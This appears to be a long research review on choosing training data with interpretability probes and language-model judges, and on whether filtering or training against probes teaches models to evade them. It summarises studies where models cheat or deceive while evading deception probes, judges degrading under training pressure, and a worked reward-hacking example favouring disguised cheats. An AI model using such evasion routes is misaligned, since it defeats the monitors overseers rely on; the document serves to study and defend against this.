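In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several failures to training data without examining the model's internals. They argue that developers build training data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models learn accidental associations between a dataset's style and that behaviour. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

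Their search tool, SURF, starts with a written description of a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five attributes, such as "asks about science" and "demands a yes-or-no answer". The model under test responds, and a judge scores each response for the failure. Attributes from the highest-scoring prompts become more likely to appear in the next round. SURF doesn't need access to a model's weights, so Murray and colleagues could use it on Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 as well as on open models.

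A second tool, TURF, looks for the cause in the training data.

1. For every training example, a language model lists ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the response. TURF groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters.
2. Given a bad response, it picks out the attributes that make the response bad.
3. It retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes from the training data.
4. It counts which prompt attributes occur most often in those examples. The attribute of the failing prompt with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

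Murray and colleagues applied TURF to Tülu 3, an assistant that Ai2 built from Llama 3.1 and released with its training data. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user merely phrased a question formally. TURF linked the code to formal vocabulary in the prompts. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

The researchers also found that Tülu 3 had learned from a maths dataset to associate LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with calling a Python library for algebra. Adding LaTeX to ordinary maths questions increased its use of the library by 50%. The model's accuracy fell because it could not run the code and often invented the output.

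A high count in step 4 is only a clue, since an attribute that is common across the dataset gets a high count for almost any behaviour. The best evidence comes from a failure that Murray and colleagues tested by retraining. About 250 training examples correct a false claim about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

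Removing some of these examples made the model reject fewer true claims, and so did adding examples that accept true claims. The retrained models still rejected over 90% of false claims. Removing the rest of the dataset, about 11,000 prompts meant to make the model less sycophantic, also reduced unwarranted contradictions, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

Murray and colleagues did not compare TURF with a probe, so their results show that internals are unnecessary for some failures, but they don't show that behavioural tracing works better. TURF also requires the training responses to resemble the bad output. Training on incorrectly solved maths problems can cause a model to give an "evil" answer, but TURF would be unlikely to link that answer to those problems.

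### When a language-model judge won

The probe did well in Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice, which also included other methods that use model internals, as well as a judge. Each method removed the half of the data it ranked highest.

| Method | Share of financial examples removed (%) | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7 |
| Random deletion | 50.3 | 13.9 |
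| Influence (EK-FAC) | 70.8 | 12.2 |
| Activation differences | 67.6 | 6.1 |
| Probe | 76.4 | 2.7 |
| Language-model judge | 97.3 | 0.0 |
| Known labels | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Selecting examples with the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, worked as well as using the known labels to delete every financial example. Its instructions were more demanding than those of Goodfire's judge. It had to ignore each example's topic and look for patterns that could indirectly encourage the behaviour, such as accepting a false premise or avoiding disagreement.

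This was an easy task for a judge because risky financial advice looks quite different from ordinary conversation. The table again shows that detection and filtering are different. Influence removed slightly more of the financial examples than activation differences did, but left twice as many misaligned answers.

On most of Rosser and Lee's seven broader behaviours, the same judge did no better than random deletion, just like the probes. Sometimes even perfect detection may not help. A simple search can find all the bold text in a dataset, yet when Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting, the trained model used bold in just as many responses. (A reader who attempted a quick replication reported that removing it from the right examples did help.)

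Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* also reports that filtering often works surprisingly poorly, and considers seven possible explanations. It analyses three traits in Gemini: negative emotion, date confusion and blackmail. Rewriting examples sometimes works where deleting them doesn't, so when a judge's filter fails, the problem may be the deletion rather than how the judge ranked the examples.

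### Why planted failures can mislead

Researchers often plant a failure so that they know which examples caused it, as Kowal and colleagues did when they evaluated Concept Influence. Planted failures may be unusually easy to find in a model's activations.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have an unwanted or unusual behaviour. They trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

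They then tried to find the quirks using several interpretability tools. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led to the correct quirk 41% of the time. When the researchers mixed the quirk into OLMo 2's normal preference training instead of adding it afterwards, the average was only 11%. Quirk examples made up under 2.5% of the data in those runs, according to *The Model Organism Lottery*.

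Distillation also made the quirks harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 further models on responses written by models that already had a quirk or were instructed to act as if they did. The oracle averaged 16% on students whose teachers had been trained to have a quirk, and about 6% when that training was DPO. Many real preference datasets, including OLMo 2's, also consist of responses written by other models, so the side effects of training on them may be similarly hard to read from activations.

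Adding ordinary data is not enough by itself to make a planted failure realistic. Diluting the quirk with an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. With OLMo 2, it lowered the oracle's accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

The experiment tested tools for discovering quirks, not for selecting data, and its models had only about a billion parameters. Its results apply most directly to methods that look for unknown failures by comparing a model before and after training. Goodfire's probe should be less vulnerable, because Goodfire computed its direction from labelled responses using the SFT model, which had not yet learned the failure. That direction doesn't depend on how strongly the failure later shows up in the DPO model's activations.

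Planted failures can make judges, too, look better than they are, as the financial examples probably did. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that existing model organisms behave unnaturally in general and that researchers should build more natural ones. The best test cases for data selection are failures that nobody planted, like OLMo 2's.

### Choosing a method

If a failure is known and visible in the training responses, a developer should start with a keyword search or a judge. Both are quick to set up and give reasons that people can check. At Goodfire's prices, judging 10,000 preference pairs would cost about $13, so cost is no reason to build a probe for a small dataset.

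A probe is more attractive when the failure is known but the examples that teach it look harmless. The persona-vector experiment is the best evidence for this, though probes should still be compared against a judge asked about indirect effects. If every example looks bad in the same way, influence may distinguish them better than a toxicity score or a harm classifier. Both probes and influence require access to the model's weights.

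Unknown failures are harder to search for by behaviour. SURF can find surprising cases, but someone has to describe the type of failure first. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this by comparing the probabilities two models assign to each word in a large collection of texts. It combines these probabilities with a third model's representations of the words and trains an SAE on them. The SAE groups the contexts where one model predicts better. This can reveal differences in, for example, how well the models predict exclamation marks after emotional statements, but it doesn't trace those differences to training examples.

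Goodfire argues that features suit this search better than text embeddings, which merge every aspect of an example into a single vector. Its discovery of the fan fiction about dying fish supports this, since hardly anyone would have written a test for it. But nobody has shown that a capable language model reading samples of the same data would have missed the pattern. An SAE is a reasonable choice for exploring a dataset if people read the examples it groups together and confirm the result by retraining.

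Cost matters more for very large datasets. With 38 million pairs, a hundred times as many as in the OLMo 2 study, scoring would cost about $50,000 with the judge and $3,000 with an existing probe. A developer could rank all the pairs with the probe and run the judge on only the top tenth, for a total of about $8,000. This would filter out many of the probe's false alarms but miss the bad examples that the probe had ranked too low. Judging a random sample of the remaining pairs would show roughly how many bad examples were missed.

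## Why selection might teach a model to hide a feature

The bad examples that a probe misses stay in the training data, and the model learns from them. A developer who repeatedly filters and retrains could therefore end up with a model that still misbehaves, but in ways the probe doesn't detect. This would also matter beyond data selection. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that interpretability tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, and a model that had learned to evade such tools would be harder to catch misbehaving.

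The pressure on a model to hide a feature depends on whether the probe is used in the loss, in a reward, or only to choose data.

### Putting the probe in the loss

The pressure is strongest when the loss includes the probe's output. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 toxic online comments and wanted it to learn from the comments without becoming more toxic. For a text with average activations $\mathbf{a}$, the loss was

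$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, p, \qquad p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{a} + b)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $p$ is the probability of toxicity according to a frozen probe, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the activations is $\lambda\, p(1-p)\,\mathbf{w}$, so each update pushes the activations against the probe's direction, $\mathbf{w}$. This can lower the penalty without changing the model's output.

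In the toy network from the first section, the direction was (0.8, 0.6), and an input with activations (3, 1) had a projection of 3.0. Moving the activations to (0.6, −0.8) reduces that projection to zero, but the projection onto the perpendicular direction (0.6, −0.8) stays at 1.0. If the perpendicular direction also carries information about the concept, a second probe could still detect the concept.

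### Putting the probe in the reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract the probe's score from the reward for each response $y$, giving $R(y) = r(y) - \lambda\, p(y)$. Standard methods then change the weights in proportion to

$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training treats $R(y)$ as a fixed number, so the gradient passes through the probability of the text but not through the probe. The update therefore doesn't directly favour producing the same text with different activations. It does favour texts with low probe scores, so if a disguised cheat scores lower than an open one, training will make disguised cheats more common. The activations may change too, but only as a side effect of changing the weights.

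### Using the probe only to choose data

When a developer uses a probe to filter a dataset before training, the gradient is the sum of the ordinary gradients for the remaining examples. Changing the activations on a text would not restore a deleted example or reduce the loss, so training does not directly reward changing them. In Goodfire's repair of OLMo 2, other models had written the responses, and Goodfire scored them with the SFT model before DPO began, so nothing the model learned during DPO could affect which pairs were missing.

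Wehner and Fritz also used a probe to choose training pairs. Gemma wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, the response with the lowest probe score became the preferred one and the response with the highest became the rejected one. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of these responses, so no gradient passes through the probe. Toxicity was easier to detect in Gemma's activations after this training than after training on pairs chosen by a text classifier.

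Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training gives the model an incentive to keep the features that distinguish the two responses, whereas a gradient through the probe lets the model evade the probe directly. The claim about gradients follows from the loss. The claim about incentives is less convincing because the pairs selected with the classifier also consist of two texts, and neither version of DPO exposes the model to the detector used to select the pairs. They ran each experiment only once, so the difference may also be noise.

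### How pressure builds up when the model writes its own data

Choosing data is less safe when the model writes the data itself. Let $a(y)$ be 1 if a response passes the filter and 0 if it doesn't, and let $A$ be the share of the model's responses that pass. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the responses that passed, the first update moves the weights in the direction

$$\frac{1}{A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,a(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = \nabla_\theta \log A$$

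where each text's score counts as fixed. This is the reinforcement-learning update with a reward of 1 for passing the filter. It makes passing responses more common, whether they pass because they are good or because the probe misses what is wrong with them. In a single round, the filter never scores anything the model writes after the update. If the loop repeats, the model's new responses go through the filter too, and any wording that happens to evade the probe gets reinforced.

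Information from a monitor can also influence training through the developer's own decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), argues that pressure accumulates whenever such information influences training in any way. He quotes a fable by the researcher known as Davidad, in which Frog puts a model's written reasoning in a box that blocks gradients and Toad points out that there is still selection pressure. OpenAI has raised a similar concern that fixing only the flaws in training environments that a monitor reveals might push models towards forms of cheating that the monitor misses, though OpenAI had found no evidence of this effect.

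### An invented example of repeated filtering

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 flattering responses that a developer wants to remove. In 800 of them the flattery is blunt, and the probe catches 90% of these. In the other 200 it is subtle, and the probe catches 20%. Filtering leaves 80 blunt responses and 160 subtle ones. The number of flattering responses has fallen by 76%, but the share that are subtle has risen from 20% to 67%.

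Running the same probe over the same data again would find nothing new. But suppose a model trained on the remaining data writes 240 new flattering responses, 80 blunt and 160 subtle, the same proportions as in that data. The probe catches 90% of the blunt ones and 20% of the subtle ones, 104 in total. That is 43%, down from 76% in the first round. The rate falls because a larger share of the flattery is subtle, even though the model has hidden nothing and the probe detects each type as well as before.

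Further rounds can go very differently depending on what happens between them. The first column of results below assumes the model reproduces only the flattery left by the previous round. The second assumes other training brings the total back to 1,000 each time without changing the proportions.

| Round | Share caught by the probe | Flattering responses left, no regrowth | Flattering responses left, full regrowth |
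|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 43% | 136 | 567 |
| 3 | 24% | 103 | 759 |

The probe catches the same share in both cases, so you can't tell from that share whether filtering is still working. Without regrowth, every round reduces both types of flattery. With full regrowth, nearly all the flattery eventually becomes subtle and about 800 of every 1,000 flattering responses survive each round.

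*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* makes the same distinction with an analogy to evolution. In the analogy, a robot measures activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in anger, and removes the angriest half of humanity whenever the population passes a million. Over many generations, people would evolve to produce anger in another part of the brain. If the robot did this once and evolution then stopped, the remaining people really would be calmer. The essay concludes that developers should not train a model on capabilities during or after training it with interpretability techniques, and should run their evaluations on the earlier version.

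The arithmetic supports the worry about regrowth, and real training could also produce new kinds of flattery that the probe misses entirely. But the proposed rule would be hard to follow for data selection, which often happens at the SFT or preference stage, before further training. Stopping after one round doesn't remove the problem either, because most of the flattery that remains is already subtle.

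### Changed mixtures, drift and hiding

A falling detection rate can therefore come from a change in the mix of bad examples. A developer can check for this by sorting the examples into types and measuring the detection rate for each. In the flattery example, the rates would still be 90% and 20%, and the fix would be a probe that better detects subtle flattery.

Another possible cause is representation drift. Training changes the weights, so the same text produces different activations, and a direction computed before training may no longer match the feature. This can happen even when the training doesn't involve a probe. A new probe trained on the new activations may work as well as the old one did.

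Hiding in the strict sense requires more than either of these. The model has to keep the unwanted behaviour, and training has to favour a change because it defeats the probe. The model may learn new wording that the probe scores as harmless, or it may represent the same text differently. New wording is more likely when the probe affects only the reward or the choice of data, whereas a gradient through the probe can change the activations directly.

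When a model writes its own training data, it can be hard to tell whether filtering has only changed the mix of examples or has taught the model to hide the feature. If subtle flattery becomes more common only because the filter removed the blunt kind, the model has learned from a biased sample. If the model then starts to flatter subtly on prompts where it used to flatter bluntly, because those responses kept passing the filter, it has learned to evade the filter. Both can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone.

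### The case for keeping internals as a test

Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on how the model arrived at it or on the techniques used to inspect that process. Developers need those techniques to detect misbehaviour, and he thinks training on them quickly destroys their value. His main evidence is an OpenAI experiment in which models penalised for writing about cheating in their reasoning eventually cheated without mentioning it.

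Eliezer Yudkowsky put the concern more generally in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes this line and defines interpretability-in-the-loop training as feeding an interpretability system's output into a loss or reward function. Filtering a fixed dataset falls outside that definition, but Mowshowitz's warning about indirect pressure applies to it.

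Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues more narrowly that developers should have some measure of alignment that they don't train on, and that they shouldn't train on anything remotely similar to it either. This would still let developers use a probe to select data, provided they keep a sufficiently different detector out of training.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why a test is more useful if it hasn't been used in training. If someone asks passers-by to translate a phrase into French, a correct answer probably comes from a French speaker. If they instead put up a poster offering a million pounds for one particular French sentence, the answer could come from anyone, because people can look it up. Filtering texts that other people or models wrote is like asking passers-by, while repeatedly filtering a model's own responses is closer to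 putting up the poster.

The essay also considers the objection that the test may be too weak to help. If only 1% of candidate models are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, then a model that passes still has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. Keeping a detector out of training can only preserve the accuracy it already has.

### The case for finding out by experiment

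Neel Nanda argues that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its written reasoning, and few have tried training on its internals. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. Whether either is acceptable depends on how well it works and what it breaks, which experiments can measure. Developers might also be able to use internals to specify goals that are hard to specify through behaviour, such as acting well for the right reasons and not because the model has noticed a test.

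*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* takes a middle position. It argues that developers already train on many imperfect proxies for alignment, and that some of these are more useful in training while others are better kept for evaluation. How well a developer can measure the result then depends on which proxies they left out of training.

Nanda also questions whether interpretability is good enough to serve as a test, since he saw Anthropic's use of it in safety assessments as experimental. That objection has weakened. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. Lindsey explains that Anthropic increasingly needs to monitor activations because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. However, Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider its tools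 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether independent detectors would still work after training. Nanda points out that interpretability includes many techniques, so nonlinear probes, activation oracles or probes for other concepts may still work if training defeats linear probes. One reply is that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and then its activations, but after training on activations there is no deeper level to check.

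A second detector helps only if it misses different cases from the first. In the flattery example, another probe that caught 20% of subtle flattery would miss most of the same responses and give the same false reassurance. A language-model judge that caught 80% would find 128 of the 160 subtle responses left after the first round. Training two probes on different examples doesn't make them independent enough. One proposed way to measure independence is to train a model with a known fault against one detector, then measure how much worse the other detectors become at finding what remains of the fault.

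The two sides also differ on whether training will find an honest solution before an evasive one. Nanda expects gradient descent to find the easiest solution, so a probe need not be unbeatable if behaving well is easier than evading it. Mowshowitz accepts that evasion is harder to find than honesty, but expects training to find it under enough pressure.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose a coding model's reward is 1 point for passing its tests, minus the probe's score for cheating. An open cheat always passes but scores 0.9 on the probe, so its reward is 0.1. A disguised cheat always passes and scores only 0.2, so its reward is 0.8. An honest attempt scores zero on the probe but passes only 40% of the time, so its average reward is 0.4.

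Disguised cheats earn the most reward, but suppose the model initially produces them in only one of every million responses and makes an honest attempt in one of every ten. A run of 100,000 responses would include about 10,000 honest attempts and probably no disguised cheats, so training would make the model more honest. At the same starting rate, a run of 10 million would include about ten disguised cheats for training to reinforce. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time instead, they would earn more reward than disguised cheats, and a longer run would no longer favour evasion.

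Selecting data to reduce flattery should usually be one of the easier cases, since the model can already write plain answers and the data left after filtering contain plenty of them. It becomes harder if a later stage of training rewards the model for pleasing users. Subtle flattery may then get more reward than a plain answer, and a filter that misses subtle flattery does nothing to offset that advantage.

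## Testing whether the feature is still detectable after retraining

To find out whether retraining removed a failure or only made it harder to detect, a developer needs held-out probes, which are not used to choose the data, and a separate measure of the model's behaviour. In the published experiment closest to data selection, held-out probes still worked well after one round. No published study seems to have run the same test over several rounds.

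### One round of selection with a probe

In that experiment, Wehner and Fritz chose DPO pairs for Gemma-3-1B with either toxicity probes or a text classifier. They measured toxicity on 100 new comments and tested three kinds of probe on the retrained model: the probes used to choose the pairs, two held-out probes, and two new probes trained on that model's activations. Before DPO, 23% of responses were toxic.

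| Pairs chosen by | Toxic responses after DPO (%) | AUC, selecting probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11 | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Average of ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

After retraining, the probe that chose the training pairs still detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.977. Its AUC should have been low if the model had learned to hide toxicity from it. The held-out and new probes also detected toxicity better than they did when the classifier chose the pairs. Wehner and Fritz attribute this to the incentives of preference training.

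Labeling errors could also explain the lower AUC. The same text classifier selected the baseline's training pairs, measured toxicity in every version and provided the toxicity labels for computing AUC. DPO trained the baseline model to write responses that this classifier scores as harmless, so a larger share of the few it still labels toxic may be mistakes. A good probe would score those mislabeled responses as harmless, which would lower its AUC. Using the same classifier to select pairs and measure toxicity may also make the baseline's 11% look better than it should next to the probe's 14%.

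With only one run of each version, the differences could also be noise. If Wehner and Fritz computed AUC on the same 100 comments, the baseline had only 11 toxic responses, so an AUC of 0.87 would have a standard error of about 0.07, as large as the gap between 0.866 and 0.938. The experiment covered one round on a small model, and toxicity is easy to see in text, so the result may not hold for a failure such as dishonesty. Wehner and Fritz note that they can't tell whether training removed the toxic reasoning or only stopped it from reaching the output.

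A feature can also become easier to detect for reasons unrelated to probes. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied training methods that discourage language models from relying on known biases. The harder a method pushed a model towards unbiased predictions, the more of the bias they could extract from its activations.

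### Sending gradients through the probe

Training puts much more pressure on a feature when gradients pass through the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (ETH Zurich and Tübingen, 2026) trained models to be safer or more honest using probes as the only signal. The safety experiments used a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour and a version of Mistral 7B that had never learned to refuse. At each step, the model wrote responses, the probe scored their activations, and the gradient changed the model's weights to lower the score. A second term in the loss kept the model close to the original on ordinary prompts.

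When the probe stayed frozen, it soon stopped flagging any of the model's texts, but harmfulness remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless texts had fallen together until both were below the alarm threshold.

AUC can miss this kind of change because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmful texts score between 2 and 4, harmless texts score between −3 and −1, and the threshold is 0. If every score falls by 5, the AUC is still 1.0, but the probe no longer flags anything. Wehner and Fritz suspect that a milder version of this happened when they put a probe in the SFT loss. A developer should therefore record both the probe's AUC and the share of failures it catches at its original threshold.

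The ETH Zurich researchers got better results when they kept training the probe on the model as it changed, and harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, the score on an honesty test rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. General ability stayed close to that of the original models.

The researchers then trained new linear probes on the retrained models. For harmfulness, these probes reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes worked about equally well on models that had been trained against a frozen probe, so the feature was still detectable in those models even though the old probe was no longer useful.

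These results have some limits. The safer models almost never refused explicitly, and many of their responses, especially Mistral's, were broken text. The honesty experiment did not have this problem. The AUC figures come from the best layer in each model. The main tests of the new probes also used texts from existing datasets, so they show that the models still represent harmfulness when given familiar examples, but not that a probe would catch harmful responses that a retrained model generates.

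### The warning about refreshing probes

Nanda is more worried about methods that regularly retrain the probe than about those that keep it frozen. He argues that after training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably train a new probe that works. If the developer keeps replacing the probe during training, the model is trained against whatever is still detectable, and its activations may become hard for any probe to decode. He also expected that refreshing the probe would make the training more effective.

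The ETH Zurich results support Nanda's expectation about effectiveness. So far they give little support to the worry about readability, although some later layers became harder to read in a third version, where the researchers discarded the probe after every step and trained a new one from scratch. The AUC at the best layer fell by at most 0.04. But training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and Nanda's warning is about what happens eventually. Testing that warning would require a much longer run and checks on more than the best layer.

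For data selection, the warning applies to a developer who trains a new probe after each round and uses it to choose the next round's data. The pressure should be much weaker than in the ETH Zurich study, because the probe only filters data and no gradient passes through it. Training a new probe only to measure the finished model adds no pressure.

### When training with lie detectors makes models honest

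Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case between filtering and training directly against a probe. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie-detecting probe on 5% of it. They used the probe only to help label the remaining pairs. The labelling rule simulated people who dislike lies but often can't recognise them, so it usually preferred the deceptive answer when the probe missed the lie.

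Cundy and Gleave then used these labels to train Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. One was DPO, which trained it on the existing pairs. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model generated its own answers and a reward model trained on the labels scored them.

| Training | Lies caught by the probe during labelling (%) | Deceptive answers after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82 | 15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 95 | 8 |
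| Reinforcement learning | 57 | 93 |

DPO seems to have copied the labels, including their errors. With a probe that catches 82% of lies, the labelling rule would prefer the lie in roughly a fifth of pairs, close to the 15% of answers that were deceptive. Reinforcement learning could produce much more deception because the model tried many answers and learned which kinds got a high reward. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from the original model prevented this.

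Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches over 90% of lies, learning from existing responses, keeping the model close to an honest reference, and monitoring it with held-out detectors. Filtering a fixed dataset automatically meets the condition of learning from existing responses. They tested only one dataset, in which the lies directly contradicted information in the prompt, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

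*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating arose naturally, and lowered the reward when a deception probe was triggered. Training produced honest models when both this penalty and the penalty for moving away from the original model were high enough. With weaker penalties, some models continued to deceive without triggering the probe.

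In one set of experiments, the probe penalty encouraged changes in the text but not in the activations. The activations drifted with or without the penalty, so ordinary training can weaken a probe too.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report a conflicting result in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They gave Qwen3-4B coding problems with a loophole and found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to change the activations as well as the text. The activations changed later, after cheating had already become common. Wong et al. suspect that earlier experiments, which used measures such as length penalties to encourage cheating, may not carry over to other settings. Until someone resolves the disagreement, developers should test for changes in both the activations and the text.

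Ordinary training does not always damage probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for unsafe requests in four model families. Probes trained on a base model remained about as accurate on its instruction-tuned version and on a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The angle between the old and new models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked, so developers should measure the probe's accuracy directly.

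### Filtering over several rounds

Nobody seems to have published a study that repeats feature-guided filtering over several full rounds of retraining and tracks held-out probes throughout. The closest evidence comes from Wong and colleagues, who in some runs dropped the responses a probe flagged instead of penalising them. In those runs, the model generated new responses and the probe filtered them for 400 steps.

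This filtering caused no detectable drift in the activations, but cheating still emerged in some runs through responses that the probe failed to flag. These responses played the same role as the subtle flattery in the earlier example.

The same approach worked better in another task, where the model learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses. Dropping flagged responses, combined with a lower threshold and easier questions, cut this sycophancy by 22 percentage points, to the level of the model trained without the faulty reward. In a third task, writing biographies, the probe caught 68% of the fabrications in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. The improved method reduced fabrication by only 9 percentage points.

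These conditions are harder than those in most data selection because the reward kept reinforcing the failure and the model generated all of its own training data.

Others have studied or proposed repeated filtering without tracking a feature. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) trained a model on images and captions, used it to filter the data for the next model, and repeated the process. Performance improved over the rounds, but the goal was to improve accuracy on standard tasks rather than to remove a failure.

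*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2025) proposes filtering pretraining data for safety repeatedly, using each model to judge the documents for the next. If every round removes a share $p$ of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after $n$ rounds is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.76$, three rounds would leave only 1.4%. But $p$ will probably fall, because the remaining cases are harder to catch. In the flattery example, where the first round also removed 76%, about 10% was left after three rounds even without regrowth. Young acknowledges that returns may diminish and calls for experiments, but the paper includes none.

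### Checks for each round

Until such experiments exist, a developer who filters training data repeatedly has to check directly whether the feature is still present but hidden from the original probe. Most of these checks need little compute compared with retraining, because they reuse the old model and the examples used to build that probe.

1. **Set aside held-out probes before the first round.** Train them on different examples and at different layers from the selecting probe, with labels from another source if possible. Different directions are not enough. Wehner and Fritz's probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, but they all read the same layer and learned from the same classifier's labels.
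2. **Score the data with a frozen copy of the original model.** The new model's activations then can't affect which examples the filter removes.
3. **Measure the failure without a probe.** Use people, a language-model judge or a direct count, such as how often the model cheats on a test. Avoid any classifier that helped to choose the data.
4. **Apply the original and held-out probes to the new model.** Record their AUC and the share of failures they catch at the old threshold.
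5. **Run the new model's failures through the old model.** This separates changes in the text from changes in the activations.
6. **Train a new probe on the new model.** Test it on responses that the new model wrote, as well as on the original examples.
7. **Repeat the checks on a control model.** Retrain it after deleting the same number of examples at random, to see how much the probes weaken anyway.

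A held-out detector can fail along with the one used in training if both are of the same kind. When Wong and colleagues used a language-model judge as the monitor during training, its accuracy on the model's responses fell by 43%, and that of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. It is therefore worth holding out at least one detector of a different kind, such as a judge if a probe was used to choose the data.

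A probe can also stop being held out without being used in training. If a developer has ten retrained models and releases the one that scores best on the probe, the probe has been used to select the model. The developer should keep one probe unused until the final model is ready.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B with reinforcement learning to retract or correct its own false claims, using probes to reward good corrections. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the text, so changes in the trained model's activations could not raise the reward. The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, though only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.

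After training, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to pick the best of 32 corrections, reading activations from either the original model or the trained one. Both worked equally well, so the probes still worked on the trained model after this much training. They tested this on one run and caution that further training might change the result. Using a frozen copy of the original model also can't protect against text that the probes misjudge, so they had a language model check that the corrections were clear and relevant.

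### Separating changed text from changed activations

Check 5 works because the old model's activations for a given text never change. If the new model's failures look harmless even to a probe on the old model, the text must have changed. To isolate a change in the activations, a developer can run the same response $y$ through both models and compare the probe's scores:

$$\text{drift}(y) = p\big(\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}}(y)\big) - p\big(\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}}(y)\big)$$

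Here $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability of the failure. A negative value means the same text looks more harmless in the new model. Wong and colleagues found an average drift of −0.24 when they penalised responses with a probe trained on other kinds of task, and no drift when they dropped flagged responses.

Testing each model's failures on both models gives four detection rates. In this made-up example, the probe's detection rate falls from 90% to less than half in both cases, but for different reasons.

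| Failures written by | Activations from | Caught if the text changed (%) | Caught if the activations changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old model | 90 | 90 |
| Old model | New model | 88 | 45 |
| New model | Old model | 50 | 88 |
| New model | New model | 48 | 44 |

If the text changed, sorting the new failures into types will show which ones the probe misses. If the activations changed, a probe trained on the new model will probably work, as it did in the ETH Zurich study.

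Either comparison needs many failures, because a detection rate of 50% measured on ten examples has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. A model that fails in 1% of its responses produces 50 failures in about 5,000 responses. A small number of failures may be enough to train a new probe, but testing the probe takes more.

The developer should also check the labels for a dishonesty probe, because a wrong answer is dishonest only if the model has learned the right one. When Tyagi and Heimersheim built their probe, they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally. A retrained model may no longer be able to answer some of those questions correctly, so the developer should repeat this filtering before training the new probe.

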